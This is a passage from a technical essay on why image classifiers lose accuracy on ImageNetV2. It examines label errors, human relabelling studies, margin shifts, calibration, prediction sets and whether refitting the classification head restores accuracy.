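Under this formula, a network that gets all five labels of an image wrong would still score 99.0%. With nine labels, the lowest possible score is 98.2%. But the reported scores for the ten best networks on PatchML, a set of artificial images with two to nine cropped ImageNet objects on a black background, are only 67% to 75%. The reported gaps of up to 6 points on ImageNetV2 are also impossible, since scores for images with up to five labels can't differ by more than 1 point.

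The researchers must have calculated something else. It may have been the share of valid labels that the network found, h/g, or a standard measure of overlap, h/(2g − h), which divides the number of labels in both lists by the number in either. If a network finds two of three labels, the printed formula gives 99.8%, while the share found is 67% and the overlap is 50%. The choice would affect the size of the gap, so the range of 0 to 6 points is hard to interpret without the code.

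### Relabelling both sets in the same way

Shankar and colleagues avoided the main problem by using the same procedure for both sets. They collected the top predictions of 72 networks on 20,000 old and 20,683 new images, which gave 182,597 different predictions. Three of the researchers then marked each prediction as correct or incorrect. In this first round, 18.2% of the old images had more than one correct label.

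The team also tested people on the same task. The five researchers who served as labellers first practised on 3,000 other images from the old set and got immediate feedback on the most difficult groups, such as terriers and monkeys. They wrote a labelling guide with entries for 431 classes and consulted an experienced dog-show judge about breeds. For the test, they drew 1,000 images from each set, balanced across classes, and shuffled them together. Each person labelled all 2,000 images, with the guide and 100 training images per class for reference, and took a median of 26 seconds per image.

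Afterwards they reviewed everyone's answers, mixed with answers from networks so that a reviewer couldn't easily tell which were human. The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals in the last two columns. AdvProp and FixRes were among the strongest networks of the time. FixRes had been trained on about a billion Instagram photographs.

| Network or person | Old set | ImageNetV2 | Gap | Interval, old set | Interval, ImageNetV2 |
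|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 81.8–86.4 | 73.2–78.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 91.9–95.0 | 86.5–90.6 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 94.0–96.7 | 87.9–91.8 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 90.0–93.5 | 89.6–93.2 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 93.1–96.0 | 92.6–95.6 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | 94.9–97.3 | 95.9–98.1 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 94.3–96.9 | 93.7–96.4 |
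| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 96.0–98.2 | 95.6–97.9 |

All the networks in the study lose 5 to 8 points of accuracy on the new images, while none of the five people loses as much as 1 point. The networks' accuracy therefore still drops when every valid answer counts as correct and the same people judge both sets.

It does make the gap smaller. ResNet-50 loses 12.8 points of top-1 accuracy on the full sets but only 8.4 points here. But about half of that reduction comes from starting at a higher accuracy. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy drops by 0.37 on the probit scale, and the same drop starting from 84.2% would be 10.5 points instead of 12.8. Only the remaining 2 points are evidence that ImageNetV2 has more images on which a valid answer counts as wrong under top-1 accuracy, and sampling error could explain them.

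The estimates that Anzaku et al. cite for images with several labels, 30.0% and 34.4%, come from this team and are consistent with a small effect. With 1,000 images from each set, the 4.4-point difference is uncertain by about 4 points. Even if accuracy on the additional images with several labels were lower by the 37 points calculated above, total accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points. The 30.0% estimate is also about 12 points higher than the same team's first-round estimate of 18.2%, probably because the final review added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images.

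The results for inanimate objects are also hard to explain by label errors or ambiguity. Shankar and colleagues consider these problems a smaller concern for ImageNet's 590 object classes than for its animal classes. If they caused the accuracy gap, it should be smaller on objects than on all classes together. But ResNet-50's gap grows from 8.4 points on all classes to 9.7 on objects, and FixRes's stays at 5.9. The best of the five people scored above 99% on the objects in both test sets.

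### Limits of the human comparison

Each set has 1,000 images, so the intervals are fairly wide. If we treat the two samples as independent, the gap is 8.4 ± 3.5 points for ResNet-50, 5.9 ± 2.3 for FixRes, 0.7 ± 1.5 for person E and 0.8 ± 2.4 for person A. People could therefore have a real gap of 2 or 3 points, but not one as large as ResNet-50's.

All five labellers co-wrote the paper, so they were unusually motivated and knew what the study was about. Persons A, B and C had also seen all the test images and their labels during the first round, so they took a six-month break to reduce the effect of memory. Persons D and E had never seen the images, and their gaps of 0.9 and 0.7 points are about the same as those of A and B, so memory probably explains little. All five had practised only on images from the old set, so if practice made any difference, it should have helped them on that set.

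It is also unclear which of the three versions of ImageNetV2 the 1,000 test images came from, since the first round of labelling covered all three. An equal mixture would be much easier than the MatchedFrequency version, because networks do better on TopImages than on the old set. The average loss of top-1 accuracy over the three versions is only about 4 points, so ResNet-50's 8.4-point loss of multi-label accuracy makes an equal mixture unlikely.

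Lists of correct answers also become outdated as networks improve. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a network with 3 billion parameters made on the relabelled part of the old set. Five experts decided that 298 of them (44%) were correct answers, unclear answers or the result of a faulty label. In the example that gave the paper its title, the network had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". The review raised the network's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

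If correct labels were missing more often in ImageNetV2, they could create an accuracy gap for strong networks. Among the mistakes they confirmed, the experts found no sign of a different kind of error there. They classed 41% of these mistakes as obvious to a person on the old set and 42% on ImageNetV2, and about two thirds on each set were confusions between similar classes. This comparison covers the types of mistake, but not how many apparent mistakes the experts removed from each set.

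### Why trained people did equally well

The human result seems to conflict with the crowd workers' votes. In the round with 40 voters, workers picked the new images 4.5 points less often than the old ones, so the new images must be less clear to at least some people.

The two groups had different tasks. Crowd workers had to spot one given class and could miss a small fence behind a wedding party, while trained labellers could answer "groom" and be right without noticing the fence. The trained labellers also had a guide, example photographs and as much time as they wanted, and they spent up to 40 minutes on one image.

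The labellers seemed to need longer slightly more often for the new photographs. The median labeller took at most 60 seconds on 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new ones. This difference of 42 images, or about 4 percentage points, is similar to the difference in the crowd workers' votes, although sampling error could account for nearly all of it. People can still label a harder photograph correctly because they can look longer or consult the guide, whereas a network does the same amount of computation for every image.

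Slightly harder images would also barely lower the accuracy of people who are nearly always right. In the earlier example, networks lost 8.1 points because 30% of the images were less clear in the new set. If trained people are 3 points less accurate on those images, their overall accuracy falls by 0.9 points, which would be hard to detect with 1,000 images.

How hard the images are for people doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Even on images that people labelled within a minute, ResNet-50's multi-label accuracy drops from 86.8% to 79.6% and FixRes's from 96.2% to 92.3%. None of the five people lost more than 1 point on these images. The remaining loss could still come from biased selection, which may favour photographs with a property that affects networks but hardly slows down a trained person. The bias-corrected gap of 3.6 points is compatible with the multi-label gap of 5 to 8 points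 because nobody has corrected the multi-label results for selection.

### What faulty labels predict for embeddings

The formula for measured accuracy also applies to linear-probe, zero-shot and k-NN scores. Extra wrong labels lower these scores by (a − b) times the increase in e, so a better embedding can lose more. If the share of wrong labels rises by 5 percentage points and b is 0.10, a classifier with a = 0.95 loses 4.3 points and one with a = 0.60 loses 2.5.

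The value of b can also differ between classification heads on the same encoder. If a trained head repeats more of the old set's systematic labelling mistakes than a zero-shot head does, it loses more undeserved credit on ImageNetV2. This would fit the larger losses of probes, but testing it directly would require comparing the two heads' answers on wrongly labelled images in both sets.

Wrong labels don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Networks also agree with each other less on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, and wrong labels can't cause this because agreement is measured without labels.

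When a photograph has several correct labels, the ones missing from the dataset affect only label-based scores, but the additional objects also affect the photograph's embedding. The embedding of a picture showing a desk, a keyboard and a mouse may lie between those of typical pictures of each object. A more cluttered test set could therefore change which photographs are neighbours and lower agreement between networks, even if the embeddings represent the photographs equally well.

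A network's ranking of classes should be less sensitive to missing labels than its top answer. If a network recognises both the groom and the fence, it may rank the fence second, which still counts as correct for top-5 accuracy. The PatchML results suggest that networks trained with one label per image can rank several objects highly, since the best ones often place most of the objects in an artificial collage near the top. Looking beyond the top answer helps less when the label is wrong, because the labelled object isn't in the image and a good network shouldn't rank it highly.

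Only about 2% of ImageNetV2 images have more than five valid labels, so five guesses can usually include them all. If missing labels are the main cause of the gap, top-5 accuracy should therefore hold up fairly well. But PNASNet's top-5 error rate is about 6 points higher on ImageNetV2 than on the original test images. Top-5 accuracy doesn't correct for every missing label, since a network may still guess five similar breeds of dog and leave out a labelled sofa. Even so, a 6-point increase is more than one would expect if the networks had recognised the labelled objects and only ranked others higher.

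## How a small shift in the embedding becomes a large loss of top-1 accuracy

Most of the additional errors on ImageNetV2 occur on images where a rival class outscores a valid label. This doesn't require a large change in the embeddings, because top-1 accuracy depends only on whether the margin, the labelled class's score minus its best rival's, is above zero. A modest general fall in margins can bring many of them below zero.

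### Accuracy as a threshold

Let f be the density of a network's margins m on the old set, so that the area under f between two values is the share of images with margins in that range. Accuracy is the area to the right of zero:

accuracy = P(m > 0)

Now suppose that every margin is lower by a small amount δ. The images that become errors are those with margins between 0 and δ, so

loss of accuracy = P(0 < m ≤ δ) ≈ δ × f(0)

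The loss of accuracy depends on how many images lie close to the decision boundary. If margins shrink by 0.3, an image with a margin of 10 is still classified correctly, but one with a margin of 0.2 becomes an error. Because the two test sets contain different photographs, δ describes the distance between two distributions rather than the movement of any individual image.

If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. ResNet-152's accuracy falls from 78.3% on the old set to 67.0% on the new one. Under this model, its mean margin falls from 0.782 to 0.440 standard deviations above zero, a shift of 0.342. Multiplying that shift by the old set's density at zero, 0.294 per standard deviation, gives an approximate loss of 10.1 points. The exact loss is larger, at 11.3 points,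 because the density at zero rises as the mean margin moves towards zero.

### How small the shift is

If equal numbers of old and new images are pooled, the two sets' mean margins are 0.342 standard deviations apart, so each is 0.171 from the overall mean. The difference between the sets therefore contributes 0.171², or 0.029, to the variance of the margin, while variation within each set contributes 1. The difference between the sets thus accounts for 2.8% of the total variance. Someone who knew only an image's margin could correctly guess which set it came from 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

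A measure that averages over the whole embedding may change even less, because only the direction w_y − w_r affects which of the two classes scores higher. Suppose embeddings vary equally in 100 independent directions, and the new ones average 0.342 standard deviations lower in one of them. If the variance in each direction is 1, the average squared distance is 200 between two old embeddings and 200.12 between an old one and a new one.

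The relevant direction also changes from image to image. If pictures of two terrier breeds shift towards each other, the average embedding of the whole set stays where it was.

The shift is small compared with the spread of the margins, but it removes 44% of the mean margin. It would also be easy to detect in the margins themselves. With 50,000 old and 10,000 new images, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.011 standard deviations, and the shift is about 30 times the standard error. If a whole-embedding score stays level, this may only mean that the score gives little weight to the directions that separate similar classes.

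### If the margins aren't normal

The worked example assumes that margins are normally distributed with the same spread in both sets, and that the whole distribution shifts by the same amount. Accuracy alone can't confirm these assumptions. The same two accuracies could also arise if the mean stayed the same and the standard deviation grew by a factor of 1.78. Measuring the spread would probably reveal such a change.

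The shape of the margin distribution matters most near zero. If a network gives nearly every answer, right or wrong, with high confidence, few images have margins close to zero. If the density there were 0.1 per standard deviation, the shift of 0.342 would lower accuracy by only about 3 points, and losing 11.3 points would take a shift of more than one standard deviation. The change could also affect only a small share of the images. Replacing 14% of the old images with ones that the network always misclassifies would lower its accuracy from 78.3% to 67.0% without changing the other 86%.

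Published distributions of margins on ImageNetV2 are hard to find, but two results already described allow a rough check. Guo found that all 66 classifiers in one group get the same 3.8% of images wrong in the old set and 7.3% in the new one. If these are the images beyond some fixed level of difficulty, a normal curve would have to shift by 0.32 standard deviations to produce that increase. A similar shift accounts for ordinary top-1 losses, so the increase in the hardest images seems to be about what a general shift predicts.

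A uniform shift in the margin explains top-5 accuracy less well. If we approximate a top-5 error as a margin below some fixed negative value, the shift of 0.36 implied by PNASNet's top-1 results would lower its top-5 accuracy from 96.2% to about 92.1%, but the actual figure is 90.1%. The labelled class therefore scores far below other classes somewhat more often than a uniform shift would predict. A small group of especially difficult or mislabeled images may be adding errors beyond those caused by the general shift.

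### Confidence and calibration

Confidence, the probability a network assigns to its top answer, measures how clearly that answer beats the others and requires no labels. If average confidence falls as much as accuracy on the new images, the network's scores reflect the added difficulty. If it falls less, the head is more confident relative to its accuracy than it was on the old set.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on both sets in *Beyond Overconfidence*. To measure calibration error, they sorted the images into 15 equal groups by confidence, calculated the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences. For example, a group with 80% average confidence and 80% accuracy has no calibration error.

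The three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on the old set. ConvNeXt is 86.2% accurate and has a calibration error of 9.4 points, so its average confidence must be around 77%. The calibration error of these three falls by 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNetV2. The older Swin, ViT and ResNet networks are overconfident on the old set, and their calibration error rises by 1.6 to 5.1 points on ImageNetV2.

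These opposite results both occur because confidence falls less than accuracy. The study doesn't give average confidences, but we can estimate the changes. The trend line for ordinary networks predicts that a model as accurate as ConvNeXt will lose about 10 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. If ConvNeXt's underconfidence shrinks by 2 to 4 points, its confidence must fall by 6 to 8. For an older network that loses 12 points of accuracy, confidence would fall by roughly 7 to 10. In both cases, the drop in confidence is more than half the drop in accuracy.

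Wrong labels may cause some of the remaining overconfidence. A network that is 95% sure of "suspension bridge" looks overconfident when the label is "pier", even if the picture shows only the bridge. Wrong labels account for 0 to 3.5 points of ResNet-50's accuracy gap, depending on which relabelling is used. An effect of that size could explain much of the 1.6 to 5.1 point rise in calibration error.

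Recalibrating on old images improves calibration on the new ones for only some networks. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out images. It can't change which class has the highest score. On the old set, it reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 9.4 points to 1.6 and ViT's from 3.8 to 2.1. On ImageNetV2, recalibration still helped ConvNeXt, ViT and ResNet, but it made EVA's calibration worse. A likely reason is that EVA was underconfident at first, so its accuracy could fall somewhat before it became overconfident, and recalibration removed that margin.

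### Prediction sets and abstention

A network can also return several classes to indicate uncertainty. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to find a probability threshold that 95% of the correct labels reach, then returns every class at or above that threshold for each new image. If the labelled and new images come from the same population, these sets contain the correct label 95% of the time, a share called coverage.

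*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) compares several such methods on both test sets. One method returns only the top class when confidence is high enough. Otherwise it returns all 1,000 classes, which amounts to abstaining. The table shows how large the ordinary sets had to be for 95% coverage and how often this method had to abstain.

| Network | Average set, old | Average set, ImageNetV2 | Abstentions, old | Abstentions, ImageNetV2 |
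|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 25% | 43% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 1.9 | 6.8 | 23% | 43% |
| Swin v2 base | 1.9 | 6.7 | 23% | 41% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 1.5 | 4.2 | 19% | 37% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 14% | 30% |

ResNet-152's prediction sets are four times as large on the new images. Even for ViT-H/14, the share of sets with more than one class rises from 22% to 54%. The thresholds for ImageNetV2 apparently come from 4,000 of its own images, since coverage there is again 95%. The growth in set size therefore measures the added uncertainty at the same coverage. The study doesn't report how much coverage would fall with thresholds fitted on the old images, which is what a user unaware of the shift would experience.

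Wrong labels can make prediction sets much larger. If 12% of the labels are wrong, prediction sets with 95% coverage must contain the wrong label for at least 7% of the images, so the network has to list many classes that aren't in the picture. ResNet-50 predicts fewer of the wrong labels on ImageNetV2 than on the old test set. If other networks do too, their prediction sets would have to grow even if the images in both test sets were equally hard to recognise.

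Another method starts with the most probable class and adds others until their probabilities total 95%, so its coverage depends directly on the network's probabilities. For ResNet-152, coverage was 96.8% on the old test images and 97.5% on the new ones, while the average prediction set grew from 45 classes to 190. The probabilities evidently spread out enough on the new images that the prediction sets still usually contained the correct label. However, the average set size varies so much between random splits of the data that the researchers may have rescaled the probabilities for each split first.

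The abstention figures also show that confidence still separates right from wrong answers. Since coverage is 95%, confident errors make up about 5% of all images in both sets. ResNet-152's error rate on the images it answers is about 6.7% on the old set and 8.8% on the new one. A network with 70% accuracy on ImageNetV2 that abstained at random would have to skip 83% of the images to reach the same coverage, while ResNet-152 skips only 43%.

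Two other studies of selective prediction, in which a network answers only when it is confident enough, agree with this. In *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) drew 200 samples of 500 outputs each from a ViT-B/16 network on ImageNetV2. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that errors were unrelated to the confidence score in every sample. They didn't compare this with the old set, so the relationship could be weaker on ImageNetV2.

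*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) divides an image's class scores by a measure of their overall size, then uses the largest result in place of the usual confidence. This ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with similar gains on the old and new test images. It also let a ResNet-50 answer more of the new images at the accuracy it had on the old ones.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

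If a network's outputs register the shift, it should be possible to estimate its accuracy on new images without labels. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten ways of doing this. For ImageNet they used 109 ready-made networks and all three versions of ImageNetV2. They scored each method by its rank correlation with true accuracy, which is 1 if the method puts the networks in exactly the right order. Five of the results were:

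| What the method uses | Rank correlation on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement between networks | 0.996 |
| Share of images above a confidence threshold | 0.993 |
| Difference in average confidence between the sets | 0.958 |
| Whether answers survive small changes to the image | 0.845 |
| Distance of class centres from the overall centre of the embeddings | 0.323 |

The threshold method sets a cut-off so that the share of old images above it equals the network's accuracy on the old set. It then predicts that accuracy on the new set will equal the share of new images above the same cut-off.

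These rank correlations don't show whether a method predicts the right size of accuracy loss. Networks keep nearly the same order on ImageNetV2, so a method that repeated each network's old accuracy would also score close to 1, even though it would predict no loss. The difference between predicted and actual accuracy is a better test. Judging by the calibration results, a prediction based on average confidence would capture only part of the drop.

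The score in the last row is low because the spread of the class centres is a poor way to rank different architectures, whose embeddings can differ in scale and number of dimensions. In earlier studies that compared only networks with the same architecture, most correlations for methods like these were above 0.95. The low score therefore doesn't show that embeddings hold up.

### Geometry as a warning sign

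A more ambitious idea is to look for signs of future failure in the embeddings of familiar images. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat the embeddings of each class as a cloud of points. They ask how many random directions one would need to keep for two clouds to remain separable by a flat boundary at least half the time. With P classes, their formula for this number is

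N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Here D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their radius relative to the distance of their centres, and the utility Ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the clouds are compressed more than is needed to separate them. All three give most weight to the points that matter for drawing the boundary.

Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. All the networks scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained linear probes on new classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely predicted how well the probes did, but low effective dimension and low utility predicted poor results. The researchers suggest that networks with low values on these two measures have specialised too narrowly in their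 training classes.

They next examined 20 ImageNet architectures, each with two sets of trained weights, the newer of which has higher ImageNet accuracy. The markers clearly favoured one set for 14 architectures, and for 13 of these it was the older one. Across nine other datasets, such as flowers, cars and aircraft, choosing by the markers was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report that choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time, a figure that seems to cover all 20 architectures. On the same 126 comparisons, it would be about 32%. For the three vision transformers, choosing by the markers was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

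These datasets do not include ImageNetV2, which poses a different problem because it keeps the original classes. The closest test in the study used CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as added noise, and no new classes. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor in that test. The same is likely on ImageNetV2, where accuracy on the old set already predicts accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

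Under other shifts, measures of the whole embedding sometimes change when a classifier fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines frozen encoders for satellite images and finds that two measures of change in the embeddings tracked the loss of calibration in cases where the networks' confidence was misleading. The measures were CKA similarity and an estimate of how many directions the embeddings vary in. Whether whole-embedding measures also change on ImageNetV2 is an open question.

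### Distance to the boundary

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied a quantity much closer to the margin. They estimate how far an embedding z must move before the answer changes as

distance ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

where g(z) is the difference between the two highest class scores and ∇g(z) describes how fast that difference changes as z moves. For a linear head, the denominator is the length of w_y − w_r. On a correctly classified image, the distance is therefore simply the margin divided by that length.

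One study froze several encoders, trained linear heads on them, and tried to change each answer by moving the embedding no further than a fixed distance. It then compared the two encoders with the closest accuracies on each dataset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, ResNet-50 and ViT differed in accuracy by 1 percentage point, but the share of answers that changed differed by 65 points. On chest X-rays, the share that changed differed by 27 points, again with accuracies 1 point apart. The study also used datasets of simple shapes, film reviews, and film posters with plot summaries, but not ImageNetV2.

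Two networks can have the same accuracy but very different numbers of images near the decision boundary. However, Gemou and colleagues allow the same absolute distance for every encoder, so an encoder with larger embeddings may look more stable just because of their scale.

Equally accurate networks lose nearly the same amount of accuracy on ImageNetV2, although the result above, taken alone, suggests that their losses should differ considerably. If the threshold argument is right, δ × f(0) must be similar across these networks, even if their embeddings have different scales. This would make sense if networks mostly agree on which images are harder, as the earlier comparison of their errors indicates. A less clear photograph would then have a lower margin in each network, by a similar fraction of that network's spread of margins.

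### What the argument leaves open

This explains how the loss of accuracy arises but not why the margins shifted. As in the difficulty model, a shift of 0.342 standard deviations could come from the embedding, the head or the label, so calling it "a shift in the embedding" assumes part of the answer.

By this argument, a large loss of accuracy can occur without a serious failure in the encoder. The modest difference in selection frequency between the two sets is therefore a plausible cause.

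The networks' confidence scores also help distinguish the causes. Wrong labels alone would leave the distribution of confidence unchanged, because a network doesn't use the labels when it classifies a test image. On ImageNetV2, the drop in confidence appears to be more than half as large as the drop in accuracy, and prediction sets based on the network's probabilities grow, so the new images must differ from the original ones.

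One could separate the causes further by comparing margins within groups of images that have similar selection frequencies and confirmed labels. If the shift disappears, selection and labelling are enough to explain it. If it remains, the photographs must differ in some way that selection frequencies and revised labels don't capture. Both already exist for ImageNetV2 and part of the old set, so the comparison would only require running a network on those images and saving its class scores.

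## Whether the classification head is the weak part

Lower margins on the new photographs could come from either the encoder or the head. One hypothesis is that the embeddings of different classes are still separable on new images, but training has put the head's boundaries between them in the wrong places, which lowers top-1 accuracy. If so, fitting a new last layer would recover most of the lost accuracy.

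The test is to freeze the encoder, fit a new head on labelled images from the new distribution, and score it on other images from that distribution. Let A(p, q) be the accuracy of a head fitted on images from p and tested on unused images from q, always with the same number of fitting images. Then

A(old, old) − A(old, new) = [A(new, new) − A(old, new)] + [A(old, old) − A(new, new)]

The left side is the accuracy gap for such heads. The first bracket is the part of that gap due to the head, which refitting recovers. The second is the part that remains when each head is fitted to its own images, and it must come from the photographs, the labels or the embedding. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, the second bracket is close to zero.

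### Two ways to lose accuracy

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of two terrier breeds. Along the direction that separates them, their embeddings follow normal distributions with means of +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the boundary at 0, accuracy is 84.1%.

If the new photographs of both breeds lie 0.5 higher, accuracy rises to 93.3% for the first breed and falls to 69.1% for the second, or 81.2% overall. Moving the boundary to 0.5 restores overall accuracy to 84.1%. But if the means move towards each other, to +0.6 and −0.6, accuracy falls to 72.6%. The boundary at 0 is already the best one in that case, so refitting it can't help.

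Shifting both breeds in the same direction also lowers accuracy less than moving them towards each other by the same amount, because one breed gains some of the accuracy the other loses. Accuracy falls to 72.6% if each breed moves 0.4 standard deviations towards the other, but a common shift would have to exceed one standard deviation to have the same effect. With 1,000 classes, the gains and losses may not offset each other as closely. A head can also be wrong in direction rather than position if it gives weight to features that no longer help.

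### Refitting the head on new domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran this kind of test on datasets that show the same classes in several domains, such as clip art, paintings and ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all domains but one and froze the encoder. Then they fitted a linear head on images from every domain, including the held-out one, and tested it on other images from the held-out domain. They call this "cheating" because a new domain would have no labels in practice.

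The new head beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a network whose encoder had also trained on the held-back domain, although it was about 5 points lower on a few domains. So the encoder already contained most of the information needed, and the old head was not using it.

An embedding with thousands of dimensions might let a linear head fit almost anything, which would make this result trivial. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the pretrained encoder before fine-tuning. A head fitted with data from the test domain did not reliably do well on that encoder, so the useful features must have come from training on the other domains.

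They then looked for a better head that needs no labels from the new domain. Their method, domain-adjusted regression, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on the training domains, freeze the encoder, and compute the mean μ_e and covariance Σ_e of the embeddings in each domain e.
2. Multiply each embedding by Σ_e^(−1/2). This "whitening" removes correlations between directions and gives each direction a variance of 1, so that the domains become more alike.
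3. Fit one linear head to the whitened embeddings of all domains, with the constraint that it must give every class the same probability at each domain's mean. The average look of a domain then has no influence on the answer, so the mean of a new domain needn't be known.
4. For a new domain, whose covariance is also unknown, use the average of the training domains' whitening matrices.

The table compares this head with an ordinary linear head on the same frozen embeddings. Each number is the accuracy in percent, averaged over the held-out domains.

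| Dataset | Ordinary head | Domain-adjusted head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 69.2 | +3.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.9 | +1.0 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 77.7 | −0.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 42.4 | +2.3 |

These gains are far smaller than those from labelled images of the new domain. On VLCS, whitening made the best heads for the separate domains much more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72, but it didn't improve accuracy. So even when we know a better head exists, we may not be able to find it without labels.

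### Misleading backgrounds

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides more evidence for the hypothesis. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out birds on backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, so a network can do well by relying mostly on the background. Such a network does badly on images of waterbirds on land.

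Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the trained head and fitted a new one on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common the groups are in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most images. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, the same method raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 46.9% to 88.3%.

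A further experiment shows that the encoder had learned about the birds as well as the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird appeared on its matching background, and it scored only 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds.

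They also tried the method on ImageNet, fitting a new head for a frozen ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures mixed with versions whose texture an image-processing program had changed. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, almost as high as the 27.6% of a network trained entirely on the same mixture. Refitting can thus help a 1,000-class network, but here the gain was modest, and accuracy on the ImageNet validation set fell from 76.0% to 74.5%.

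Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the Waterbirds result and applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training cases had a coloured patch on the skin, while none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The average of these two groups rose by only 2.4 points. Much of the improvement in the worst group therefore came from moving the decision boundary, which caused more errors in the other group.

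Le and colleagues also examined which parts of a picture activate individual numbers in the embedding. The lesion activated some of these numbers in pictures without a patch, but the patch activated them in pictures with one. A linear head gives each number only one weight, so it can't keep the effect of the lesion and discard that of the patch. This evidence comes from a few example images, and such activation maps can be inaccurate.

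### When the encoder hasn't learned enough

A new head can only use features that the encoder has learned. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied how a small two-layer network learns two features of artificial data. The reliable feature matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The misleading feature matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but may fail elsewhere. For a simplified network, they prove that the network learns both features under ordinary training and that the misleading one grows faster at every step.

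They then applied a popular training method that penalises reliance on features whose usefulness varies between environments. In their model, this method could not learn new features and could only use those that ordinary training had already learned. In experiments with coloured digits, the final accuracy of several such methods depended heavily on how long ordinary training had lasted.

To make a network learn more features, Chen and colleagues repeatedly divide the training images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. They then train it to improve on the second group while keeping the features it uses for the first. This raised accuracy on the coloured digits and on six datasets with real changes of distribution.

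These results limit how far the head hypothesis applies, but they don't contradict the refitting experiments. Chen and colleagues accept that a new head works well when the encoder has learned the reliable feature strongly enough. Kirichenko and colleagues found a case where it hadn't. Their images showed a simple handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new head could not tell cars from trucks with high accuracy.

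Whether retraining the head can restore accuracy also depends on the kind of shift. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) constructs two examples with small networks. In the first, the new inputs are a transformed version of the old ones, and a frozen first layer may discard information that no head can recover. In the second, only the relation between the network's output and the label has changed, so adjusting the last layer is enough.

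Where one separates the encoder from the head also matters. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a two-layer linear model, a feature's weight after the second layer is the square of its weight after the first. Two features with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 after the first layer have weights of 0.81 and 0.09 after the second, so the weaker one is much harder to use. With non-linear layers, a feature can be present earlier in the network and absent from the output. So if refitting the last layer failed on ImageNetV2, the information might still exist a few layers earlier.

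### Does this carry over to ImageNetV2?

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what had changed, such as artistic style or background, and could choose images that taught the new head to ignore it. ImageNetV2 has no known change of domain or background. Published results for a head refitted on part of ImageNetV2 are hard to find.

Test-time adaptation offers indirect evidence. These methods use unlabeled test images, as they arrive, to adjust a trained network or its outputs. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested nine of them on a ResNet-50 and ten on a ViT-B/16. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent when the methods have unlimited time.

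| Network and test set | Unadapted | Worst method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 36.1 | 46.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-R | 59.5 | 52.7 | 66.2 |
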